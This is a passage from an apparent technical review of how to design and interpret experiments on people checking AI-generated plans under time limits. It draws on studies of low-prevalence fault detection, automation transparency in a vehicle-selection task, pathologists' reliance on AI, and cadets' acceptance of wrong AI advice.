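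Participants in the experiment with the 60-second limit were asked both whether the machine's information was accurate and which vehicle to send. Someone who noticed a harmless error could report it and still accept the plan. This separates noticing an error from judging its consequences, but it also prompts people to look for errors on every trial.

Experimenters can grade severity by the harm a fault causes or by how soon it becomes irreversible. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers whose automation failed without warning, grades failures the second way, by how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. For a plan, the equivalent is the time between approval and the last moment someone could undo it. A colleague has time to notice a faulty plan if it will send a train into the wrong platform in 20 minutes, but not if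 it will trip a power line in ten seconds.

How visible a planted fault is depends on where the evidence for it is. Overlapping trains can be seen in the plan itself, but confirming a missed connection may take longer than the time limit allows. In that case, a wrong acceptance reflects the limit rather than the operator's care. Experimenters should therefore measure the shortest time needed to find the evidence for each fault, and report separately on faults that can't be confirmed within the limit.

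Faults may also be concentrated in difficult plans. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of automated advice on avoiding ship collisions, made the advice wrong more often on harder problems because the experimenters considered this highly plausible in the real world. Suppose operators catch 80% of faults in easy plans and 40% in hard ones. A trial with equal numbers of faults in easy and hard plans will give a detection rate of 60%, but if four in five real faults occur in hard plans, the rate at work will be 48%.

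Finally, the planted faults need to vary. According to the driving study, people who repeatedly meet a few types of failure may become highly practised at responding to them. A dispatcher who has seen five overlapping trains in an hour will look for more, so the trial will then measure skill at finding overlaps.

### Why operators may miss more faults when faults are rare

If faults are rare, an operator has good reason to accept doubtful plans. The previous section's formula for the best criterion shows how strong this effect can be for the unhurried operator, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.53, if a wrong acceptance is ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection. When one plan in four is faulty, the operator minimises expected loss by rejecting 94% of faulty plans and about half of the sound ones. When one plan in a hundred is faulty, the best policy rejects only 23% of faulty plans, even though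 the operator is just as able to tell faulty plans from sound ones. A trial that plants faults in a quarter of its plans can therefore greatly overstate the share of faults the same people would stop at work.

Most of the direct evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people performed when targets were rare (1–30% of cases) and when about half the cases had one. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "nothing there", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability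 to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not change significantly. The shift was larger when the two conditions differed more in how often targets appeared.

The average of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results more readily, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Few comparisons had targets in less than 1% of cases. Studies with limits under six seconds did not show a significantly larger shift than studies without limits, but this is weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference because, as Caruso and colleagues point out, tasks with strict limits often have simpler displays.

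People may also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of cases. They give their conclusion in the title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Reminding operators how harmful a missed fault would be might shift their criterion, but it won't help an operator whose attention has drifted from the plan.

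Searching a picture differs from working out whether a timetable is consistent, so experiments with accept-or-reject decisions are more relevant. In the vehicle experiment with the 60-second limit, one group received advice that was 65% reliable and another received advice that was 90% reliable. Overall, the share of wrong recommendations that participants rejected did not differ significantly between the groups. Among participants with the more detailed display, those given the more reliable advice rejected a smaller share, by a small to moderate amount (0.43 standard deviations). These results modestly support the effect. But even the 90% group met an error in one trial out of ten, far more often than users of a dependable planning system would. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, noted that researchers rarely study systems that almost never fail, although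 people will rely on them in high-stakes settings.

Feedback and training affect what participants expect. Tatasciore and colleagues told participants after every mission whether the software's advice and their own choice had been correct, but few dispatchers learn so quickly whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each case was associated with a larger shift towards answering "nothing there", and concluded that laboratory studies that give such feedback may overstate this shift for workplaces that don't.

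A training session full of faulty plans can lead operators to detect more faults in the trial that follows, but also to raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers had tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Training operators on 20 faulty plans just before the trial gives them such a burst. The training should either contain faults at the same rate as the trial or take place well beforehand.

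### The first failure after a reliable run

An operator who has just caught one faulty plan is likely to read the next more carefully. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure people experience strongly affects how they deal with the system afterwards. If each operator meets 15 faults, only the first comes when the operator has had no reason to be suspicious during the session, so experimenters should report results for that fault separately.

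Some researchers give each participant a single failure. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), people in a flight simulator steered, managed fuel and monitored engines. More of them detected the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than if it came in the last ten. The same was true of people who did a simple watching task, but those who only monitored the engines detected it equally well in both periods. Experimenters should therefore vary the timing of the first fault between participants, because a fault that always comes early will make operators look more alert than they would be later in a shift.

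Detection depends on instructions as well as experience. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) told participants in an air traffic simulation how reliable to expect the automation to be, and in some conditions the expected level varied over the session. Participants were better at detecting the one conflict the automation missed if it came when they expected low reliability. Telling participants to "watch out for errors" therefore changes the result, and experimenters should use the wording that operators receive from their employer.

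Giving operators a run of correct advice before the first fault makes a trial more realistic, but measuring the run's effect requires a comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy, but the experiment cannot show how much of that reduction was due to the initial run, because every radiologist saw the same 10 correct suggestions first.

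*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes a trial that isolates the effect of earlier experience with automation. Participants classified vessels with the help of automation that was correct 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. After 40 classifications, it became 75% correct for both groups, and participants were not told. Because the advice was now equally reliable, any later difference between the groups must come from their earlier experience, apart from chance differences between the people in each group. A trial of plan review could vary earlier experience by showing one group 100 sound plans before the first fault and another group 10.

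### What to compare the operator with

To judge whether the review is worthwhile, experimenters need more than the detection rate of an operator working with the machine. They also need to know what would happen without the operator, without the machine, and with a cheaper safeguard. In the 200-plan example, which contained 25 feasibility faults and 25 goal faults, an automatic constraint checker (a program that compares each plan with the written rules) might catch all the feasibility faults and none of the goal faults.

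| Arrangement | Faulty plans stopped (of 50) | Sound plans refused (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 |
| Machine and automatic checker | 25 | 0 |
| Machine and operator, ample time | 30 | 15 |
| Machine and operator, short limit | 22 | 24 |
| Machine, checker and operator, ample time | 33 | 15 |

The unhurried operator looks valuable when compared with the machine alone, stopping 30 faulty plans. Compared with the checker, the same operator stops only 8 more, all of them with goal faults, and still refuses 15 sound plans. The hurried operator stops fewer faulty plans than the checker and refuses more sound ones. Without the checker arm, researchers could credit people with work that a simple program could do.

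The last row assumes that the checker doesn't change the operator's behavior. An operator who no longer has to compare entry times could spend longer on connections and catch more than 8 goal faults. Or the operator could assume that any plan that passes the checker is entirely sound, and catch fewer. The checker can also fail, for instance if someone has entered the wrong running time.

Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested a similar combination in simulated air traffic control. One tool resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself and another highlighted conflicts and near-misses. The automation failed once for each of the 192 participants. If the highlighting kept working, participants with both tools had a miss rate 8 percentage points lower than those with the resolving tool alone, and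 they detected conflicts 23.6 seconds faster. If both tools failed, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with the resolving tool alone. Participants apparently relied on the highlighting to show them where to look. A trial with an automatic checker should therefore include faults that the checker misses.

The operator-alone arm shows whether the machine's proposals help. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* reports that people were worse at noticing an automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had manual control. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites another experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

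Time limits complicate this comparison because making a plan usually takes longer than reviewing one. Suppose a dispatcher needs five minutes to make a plan and two to check the machine's. If both arms have a two-minute limit, the ratio of time required to time available is 2.5 without the machine and 1 with it. Using the same limit is right for a railway that wants to know which arrangement works better when dispatchers have only two minutes. A researcher who wants to know whether time pressure affects reviewing and planning differently should give the dispatcher working alone five minutes, so that the ratio is 1 in both arms.

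Ideally, experimenters test each arrangement under both ample and short time limits. If they test the operator with the machine under a short limit alone, they can't tell whether people missed faults because they were hurried or because the faults were hard to see. But testing every combination isn't always possible. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied specialist military operators who were available only during a limited training period. It tested them with and without automated target cues while they were alert, but only with the cues while they were tired, and had to use an earlier study for comparison.

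### The same people in every condition, or different people

In a within-subject design, each person works in every condition, such as short and ample time. The design removes differences in ability from the comparison and needs fewer people. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that 73 participants would give a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations between two displays. Detecting a standardised difference of that size with separate groups would take about 280 people in total.

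The difficulty is that people's performance changes during a trial. In the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' two experiments, participants were faster and accepted more correct advice in their second block of missions, whichever display they had. If everyone had used the new display second, practice would have made it look better than it was. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each condition. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes an air traffic simulation with eight minutes of high automation, eight of low automation and eight of high automation with malfunctions, in that order. Changes in performance between the phases could reflect practice and fatigue as well as automation.

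Counterbalancing doesn't help if one condition permanently changes how people work. Someone who starts with a short limit may learn to read only the entry times, and keep doing so when there is plenty of time. Someone who starts with ample time may learn where the connections are and find them quickly later. Experimenters can avoid this carry-over by comparing only the first block each person completed, but the trial then becomes a comparison between groups. Tatasciore and colleagues made such comparisons when they found that order had an effect.

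Mixing conditions from one trial to the next can also hide an effect. In the same experiment, missions with more and less detailed displays appeared in random order, and sensitivity did not differ between them, although earlier studies had found a benefit from the extra detail. The researchers suggested that people might need steady practice with one display to work out how to use it, and separated the conditions into blocks for their second experiment. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports a similar pattern in a simple shape-categorising task, where the gain in efficiency from automated help was less apparent when different kinds of help appeared in random order.

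A between-subject design avoids carry-over by giving each person only one condition. It is the natural choice for studying the first failure, which each person can experience only once. The groups may differ by chance, but experimenters can at least give them the same material. In the vehicle experiment with the 60-second limit, 90 of the 120 missions were identical in all four conditions. Participants were taken four at a time, one from each condition, and all four saw the missions in the same random order.

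### Training, blinding and who takes part

Participants need enough training to detect the faults, or the trial will measure ignorance of the rules. Griffiths and colleagues gave students 25 minutes of instruction and a half-hour practice session without automation before introducing the automated tools. Such practice also gives experimenters a baseline, which lets them exclude faults that even unhurried participants fail to recognise, or keep those faults and report them separately.

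Participants will know the time limit, but they can be kept unaware of which plans contain faults, how many there are, and what the experimenters expect to find. People who judge the quality of an edited plan shouldn't know whether the participant had one minute or ten to edit it. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study didn't know that the AI product was fictitious, so their decisions show how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. Professionals who know how a real system tends to behave may respond differently.

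Preregistration means publishing the main measure and the analysis before collecting data. It is especially useful here because many reasonable choices can change the result, including how to score timeouts, how to weight severe faults and whom to exclude. The researchers in the 60-second experiment excluded three people as careless because they had answered more than 5% of trials in under a second. That is sensible in a study of displays, but in a study of time pressure, someone who approves plans without reading them may be showing the behaviour the trial is meant to measure. If experimenters choose the exclusion rule after seeing the results, they can make the operators look more careful than they were.

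Students are easier to recruit than dispatchers, and they may be adequate for some questions. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals in how much the rarity of targets shifted their answers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also lists trained radiologists and airport security staff among the people who miss rare targets. But Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that experience can greatly change the size of an effect. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in their study were right more than twice as often as the least experienced.

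Students are least suitable for testing goal faults. A task students can learn in an afternoon has to include all the relevant information, whereas a dispatcher may reject a plan because of something that isn't on any screen, such as how long a particular driver usually takes to change ends. A trial with students can show that one display is better than another, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many goal faults a control room would catch.

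### How many faults and how many operators

Suppose operators review 30 faulty plans and reject them all. Their wrong acceptance rate might seem to be zero, but a group that wrongly accepts a few per cent of faulty plans would often do equally well by luck. If the true rate is p and the decisions are independent, the probability of no wrong acceptances in n faulty plans is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

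upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If operators reject all 30 faulty plans in a trial, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on their wrong-acceptance rate is about 9.5%, so the result is compatible with letting through nearly one faulty plan in ten. Supporting a rate below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 faulty plans with no wrong acceptances, or 473 with one. Even a group with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 299.

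It is hard to include many faulty plans in a trial while keeping the fault rate realistic. If one plan in a hundred is faulty, 299 faults require 29,900 plans, which would take almost 1,000 hours to review at two minutes each. If one in five is faulty, the trial needs only 1,495 plans and about 50 hours, but the operators will be more suspicious than they would be at work. One compromise is to run a large trial with frequent faults and a smaller one with rare faults, then use the second to estimate how much the detection rate falls when faults are rare. Planting faults in live work would provide more reviewing hours, but it would create risks to the service.

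The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent. Decisions by the same person usually aren't, because an operator who never opens the connections screen will miss one goal fault after another. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. If it is ρ and each operator reviews m faulty plans, then

effective sample = total decisions ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

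With 20 operators, 15 faults each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, so 300 decisions carry about as much information as 125 independent ones. If there are no wrong acceptances, the upper bound is then about 2.4%, compared with 1% for 300 independent decisions. (This is an approximation, and a trial without any errors can't provide an estimate of the correlation, so it has to come from earlier data.)

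| Operators | Faults each | Total decisions | Effective sample (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 125 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 |
| 48 | 15 | 720 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 250 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Adding operators increases the effective sample much more than adding faults. With 20 operators and a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same operator, the effective sample cannot exceed 200, however many plans they review. Single-failure experiments avoid this problem but produce only one decision per person. If the 192 participants in Bowden and colleagues' 2025 study formed four equal groups of 48, the 8-point reduction in the miss rate means that about four fewer people in a group missed the fault.

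Results can also be similar because operators review the same faults. If all 20 operators review the same 15 faulty plans, the trial has sampled only 15 faults, and most operators will miss one that is unusually well hidden. If differences between faults account for another tenth of the variation, the effective sample size falls from 125 to about 70. Experimenters can reduce this loss by drawing each operator's faults from a larger pool.

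A trial that compares two conditions needs a different calculation. Suppose operators are expected to reject 60% of faulty plans with ample time and 44% under a short limit, as in the running example. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 150 independent decisions on faulty plans in each condition. With 15 faults per operator and a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same operator, this means 24 operators per condition if the groups are separate. Fewer may be enough if the same people work under both conditions, provided that what they learn in one doesn't carry over to the other.

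## Laboratory experiments on accepting or rejecting a single recommendation

Much of the controlled evidence on hurried review comes from tasks far smaller than checking a timetable. The participant sees one recommendation, accepts or rejects it within seconds, and moves on to an unrelated case. Researchers can collect a hundred or more decisions per person this way, which makes small effects easier to find, but the tasks lack much of what makes a plan hard to check. A group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of these experiments using the same basic task, in which students send uninhabited vehicles on missions.

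### The vehicle task, step by step

Each mission offers two vehicles, which may travel by air, on land or on water. Participants compare them on travel time, discoverability (how easily others could spot them) and fuel use, and lower numbers are better on all three. Each criterion has a weight, and the right vehicle is the one that does better on criteria carrying more than half of the total. An invented mission might look like this:

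| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 20 | 25 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 30 | 35 |
| Fuel | 10% | 50 | 40 |

Vehicle 1 is initially the better choice because it is better on time and discoverability, which together carry 90% of the weight. The participant must also check a map, where four symbols mark conditions such as rain or traffic. A symbol matters only if it lies on a vehicle's route. If rain on Vehicle 1's route raises its travel time from 20 to 30, Vehicle 2 becomes the right choice because it is now better on time and fuel, which together carry 55% of the weight.

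Software called the Recommender does the same calculation. It labels its choice Plan A and the other vehicle Plan B, so selecting Plan A accepts the recommendation and selecting Plan B rejects it. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, it wrongly recommends Vehicle 1.

The researchers vary the display's transparency, meaning how much it shows about the machine's goals, reasons and expected results. The low-transparency display shows only how much weight the Recommender gave each criterion. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle it rated better on each criterion, and a graph of how it reached each score, with a symbol for every condition it included. In the example, the graph would show a travel time of 20 for Vehicle 1 with no rain symbol above it. A participant who compares the graph with the map can notice that rain was left out and reject the advice. A hurried participant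 may read only the graph, where a green border marks Vehicle 1 as better on travel time, and take that as another reason to accept the advice.

### Twelve seconds or twenty-five

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared decisions made under 25-second and 12-second limits. With less time, participants used the advice less accurately and reported higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm caused by the shorter limit.

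To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that cutting the time lowers accuracy from 82% to 76% with the plainer display. If the detailed display protected people from time pressure, accuracy with it would fall by less, perhaps from 86% to 84%. Tatasciore and Loft's result is more like a fall from 86% to 80%, in which the detailed display still improves accuracy but time pressure reduces it just as much as with the plainer display.

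Decision times from a later experiment with the same task show roughly how tight a 12-second limit is. Students who had up to 25 seconds took an average of 11.9 seconds over correct decisions with the plainer display and 10.7 with the detailed one. If those averages represent the time required, the ratio of time required to time available is just under 0.5 at 25 seconds and between 0.9 and 1 at 12. During practice missions without a recommendation, the students averaged about 14 seconds, or a ratio of about 1.2 at 12 seconds. A typical participant could probably decide within 12 seconds with the machine's help but not without it, although the students were still learning during practice, which may account for some of the difference.

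Tatasciore and Loft write that participants decided "after" 12 or 25 seconds, which could mean a fixed viewing period or a maximum limit. If it was a maximum and missing answers counted as wrong, as in the later experiment, some of the lost accuracy came from timeouts. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether people accepted more bad recommendations, rejected more good ones, or both.

Other duties seem to have a similar effect. In their 2025 paper on operator-chosen transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues note that more transparency had not offset the loss in performance from doing another task by hand at the same time.

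### More good advice accepted, no more bad advice caught

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, which supplied those decision times, also shows where the benefit of transparency comes from. Each of 131 students made 200 decisions, 100 with each display, using a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence in each recommendation.

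| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances, no confidence label | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejections, no confidence label | 72% | 73% |
| Correct acceptances, with label | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejections, with label | 72% | 73% |

Each block of 100 missions contained 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones. The detailed display led students without the labels to accept four or five more correct recommendations per block, but they still accepted about seven of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.79 to 2.18, almost entirely because they rejected fewer correct recommendations.

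From the same rates, overall accuracy for students without the labels works out to about 82% with the plainer display and 86.5% with the detailed one. These students had scored 84% in unaided practice, and the Recommender alone would have scored 75%. With the plainer display, the advice saved about two seconds per decision but didn't make the students more accurate. The comparison with unaided work is rough, because the practice consisted of only 20 missions and came before the students had much experience.

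The detailed display also made the students more inclined to accept recommendations, with c moving from −0.23 to −0.40. Tatasciore and colleagues call this a greater bias towards agreeing with the automation. The shift could be an improvement or a defect, depending on how harmful each type of error is. If accepting a bad recommendation and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, the best criterion is about −0.61 for the plainer display and −0.50 for the detailed one. The students were less inclined to accept than this with either display, so the shift brought them closer to the most accurate criterion. If accepting a bad recommendation were three times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the shift would have taken them further from the best criterion.

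The confidence labels accurately reflected the Recommender's performance, which was right on 90% of missions labelled "highly confident" and 60% of those labelled "somewhat confident". The students had learned these figures in training, and they used the labels. On highly confident missions they accepted 91% of the right recommendations and rejected 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 87% and 74% on somewhat confident missions. But sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two kinds of mission, and students with the labels performed no better overall than students without them.

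One possible reason is that the students did not rely on the higher label enough. Their rates imply an accuracy of about 88% on highly confident missions, where accepting everything unread would have scored 90%. On somewhat confident missions they scored about 82%, well above the 60% from accepting everything. Checking therefore improved accuracy only for the lower label. An organisation might still want people to check highly confident advice if a mistake would be serious, because the students rejected about three of the five wrong recommendations with that label in each block.

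### Reliability and explanation

The effect of transparency can depend on how often the machine is right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants rejected more good advice when they used the 65% reliable machine with the plainer display. The more detailed display countered this excessive suspicion and eliminated the increase. It did not remedy the less careful checking that led participants to accept bad advice from the 90% reliable machine.

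The acceptance rates in that experiment are not comparable with those from 2024, because participants could accept correctly only if they also correctly judged how accurate the machine's information was.

Most transparency experiments present an explanation and a recommendation together, so it is hard to know which one changes behaviour. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. In the experiment, 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, with up to 60 seconds per mission. One group saw no additional information about the vehicles, while the others saw a medium or high amount.

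Participants chose vehicles faster and more accurately with a recommendation, but they were worse at telling whether the additional information was accurate. The additional information sped up decisions, but it made them significantly more accurate only when participants also had a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation. Designers therefore have to weigh the better decisions people made with a recommendation against the possibly closer scrutiny they gave the information without one.

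### Letting people choose, and telling them to check

People might read an explanation they have asked for even if they pay little attention to one they receive automatically. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. Participants who could choose between the displays asked for the detailed one on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared immediately. About a fifth of these participants never asked for it.

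In the first experiment, students tended to request the detail on missions they had rated as difficult. They requested it on 40% of missions when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and 37% when it would cost less, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both experiments, participants were no more accurate when they could choose than when they had either display all the time.

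Even when students could not choose their display, the detailed one produced no significant overall gain in sensitivity in either experiment. In the second experiment, students with the detailed display showed better sensitivity than those with the plainer one in the last of three blocks, but not in the first. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people need steady practice with one display, which would matter for any trial that tests a new display on the day it is introduced.

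Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments, including these two. On average, high transparency increased correct acceptances, sensitivity and the tendency to accept, and it made correct decisions faster. It did not significantly increase correct rejections. The pooled estimate is more credible because it includes null results, but all six experiments used very similar versions of one task.

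The averages may also hide differences between people. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), more transparency led to more accurate decisions only among participants with higher attention control, which is the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore distractions. A more detailed display might therefore help only some of the operators on a shift.

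In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the machine was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not improve accuracy, but higher transparency did. Control-room operators on a tight deadline would also struggle to follow an instruction to take their time.

### Mercado, Stowers and Bhaskara

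Earlier vehicle experiments gave conflicting results on whether transparency helps people catch bad advice. According to a 2024 literature summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, teams led by Mercado and by Stowers found that transparency helped people use advice more accurately without raising their workload. But a team led by Bhaskara found that it reduced correct rejections and sensitivity, and made people more inclined to follow the machine's advice.

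The content of the displays may explain some of the disagreement. The displays in Mercado's and Stowers's experiments included statements about uncertainty, for example that nobody could be sure how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Such statements point operators to something worth checking, whereas operators may take a finished calculation as proof that the machine has already done the checking. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

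The systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers a broader range of experiments, with equally mixed results. Six of its 17 experiments asked people to respond to a machine's proposals. In two of those six, participants chose the best plan for defending a base with several vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. In another, they checked whether proposals for a drone mission violated given constraints, a task similar to looking for feasibility faults in a timetable.

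The review found an overall trend in favour of transparency. One experiment reported increases in both correct acceptances and correct rejections, a better result than the Western Australian group has usually obtained. But another found that people managing several vehicles responded more slowly to proposed plans when they had more information. A few extra seconds could matter a great deal under a 12-second deadline, though hardly at all under a five-minute one.

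Twelve of the 17 experiments used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were car drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, so some of the apparent disagreement between results could be due to chance.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Time pressure increased reliance on AI in an experiment with medical professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

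The researchers measured reliance by how far the second estimate had moved from the first, relative to its remaining distance from the AI's prediction:

reliance = |second − first| ÷ (|second − first| + |second − AI|).

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40% and the pathologist then changes the estimate to 30%, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the estimate did not move, and 1 means the pathologist adopted the AI's figure. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

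Some of that increase could be noise. A pathologist who ignores the AI but happens to say 24% the second time gets a reliance score of 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.2. The score would be above zero even if the second estimate had moved away from the AI's. If hurried estimates are less consistent, measured reliance could therefore rise without anyone giving the AI more weight. However, in a separate regression analysis, the weight on the AI's prediction also rose under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48.

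Relying more on the AI was not necessarily a mistake. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it, so hurried pathologists with the AI were more accurate on average than unhurried ones without it. The AI appeared to reduce the effect of time pressure, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The AI round also always came second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

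Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a wrong prediction overturned a correct judgement about whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, a threshold relevant to genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but 19 cases per condition are too few to give that difference much weight.

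Across both conditions, pathologists followed the AI in moving their estimates from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side 38 times, and from the wrong side to the right side 29 times. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error. A hospital could therefore judge the AI differently depending on whether it cares about treatment decisions or accurate percentages.

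Earlier studies have not settled whether people generally rely more on automation when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and others in which time limits increased dependence on automation, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less in time-critical situations. They also cite a study by Rastogi and others in which people using AI to predict students' performance found it harder to depart from the AI's suggestion when time was short.

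One possible explanation is how quickly a person can use the advice compared with working without it. A pathologist can copy a percentage in a second, but advice that takes longer to understand than the problem itself may be the first thing a hurried person ignores. An AI-generated plan could fit either case, since an operator can approve it with one action but may need several minutes to understand it.

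### Cadets, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

How often people accept wrong advice also depends on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was correct.

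For the easier images, cadets followed the AI's wrong suggestions 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, as estimated by a statistical model. The paper's lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. This information made little difference to how often the public changed their answers.

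The cadets' military education may explain the gap, but so may their greater skill at the task. In five practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. A difference remained in the model that adjusted for practice scores, although five images are a crude measure of skill. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

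Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analysed, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates how much advice people refused. If the analysis included every AI suggestion on the easier images, the cadets would have about 524 trials (236 cadets × 5 images × 4 AI conditions out of 9), which is close to their actual total of 516. The total therefore appears to include suggestions that matched the participant's first answer. Participants who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as not having switched, even though they had refused no advice.

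The experiment offers little evidence about the effect of time limits alone. It combined them with hidden parts of the aircraft to make the task harder, and it mainly compared cadets with the public, not a 7-second limit with a 10-second one.

### What these tasks leave out of plan review

All three tasks test whether people can resist a wrong recommendation, but none requires the review a dispatcher would have to do.

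| Task | What participants can do | What it lacks as a model of plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vehicle | Accept the recommendation or take the other vehicle | Linked actions, edits, professional knowledge |
| Estimating tumour cells | Give any percentage | A plan with constraints, effects on real patients |
| Identifying aircraft | Keep or change a friend-or-enemy answer | Linked actions, a third option, experienced operators |

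Rejection is unusually easy in the vehicle task because there are only two vehicles, so a participant who rejects a wrong recommendation has automatically chosen the right one. A dispatcher who rejects the overlapping three-train plan still needs a new plan for the three waiting trains. The students' correct rejection rate of about 73% is therefore a poor guide to how many faulty plans dispatchers would repair, even if they detected faults as often as the students did.

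The missions are also independent, so sending a vehicle on one does not make it unavailable for the next. Every comparison involves two vehicles, three criteria and four symbols. In a timetable, moving one train can affect others, and a proper check takes longer as the plan grows. A result obtained at 12 seconds therefore cannot be converted into an equivalent deadline for a plan with 30 trains.

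Goal faults cannot arise in the vehicle task because the written statement of each mission's purpose has no bearing on which vehicle is right. The researchers included these statements only to make the task look realistic. Participants judge whether the one alternative is better than the recommended vehicle, and the screen shows every fact they need.

The pathologists had professional knowledge, and those with more experience relied less on the AI. But both they and the aircraft spotters answered before they saw the advice, so they had their own answer to return to when the AI was wrong. An operator who sees the AI's plan first has no such answer, and could therefore follow wrong advice more often than these participants did.

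The participants also had little personally at stake. The Western Australian students could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and the cadets received a few course points for completing the survey. An operator could face far more serious consequences for approving a bad plan or for causing a long delay by rejecting a good one, so it is hard to predict whether higher stakes would lead people to accept more recommendations or fewer.

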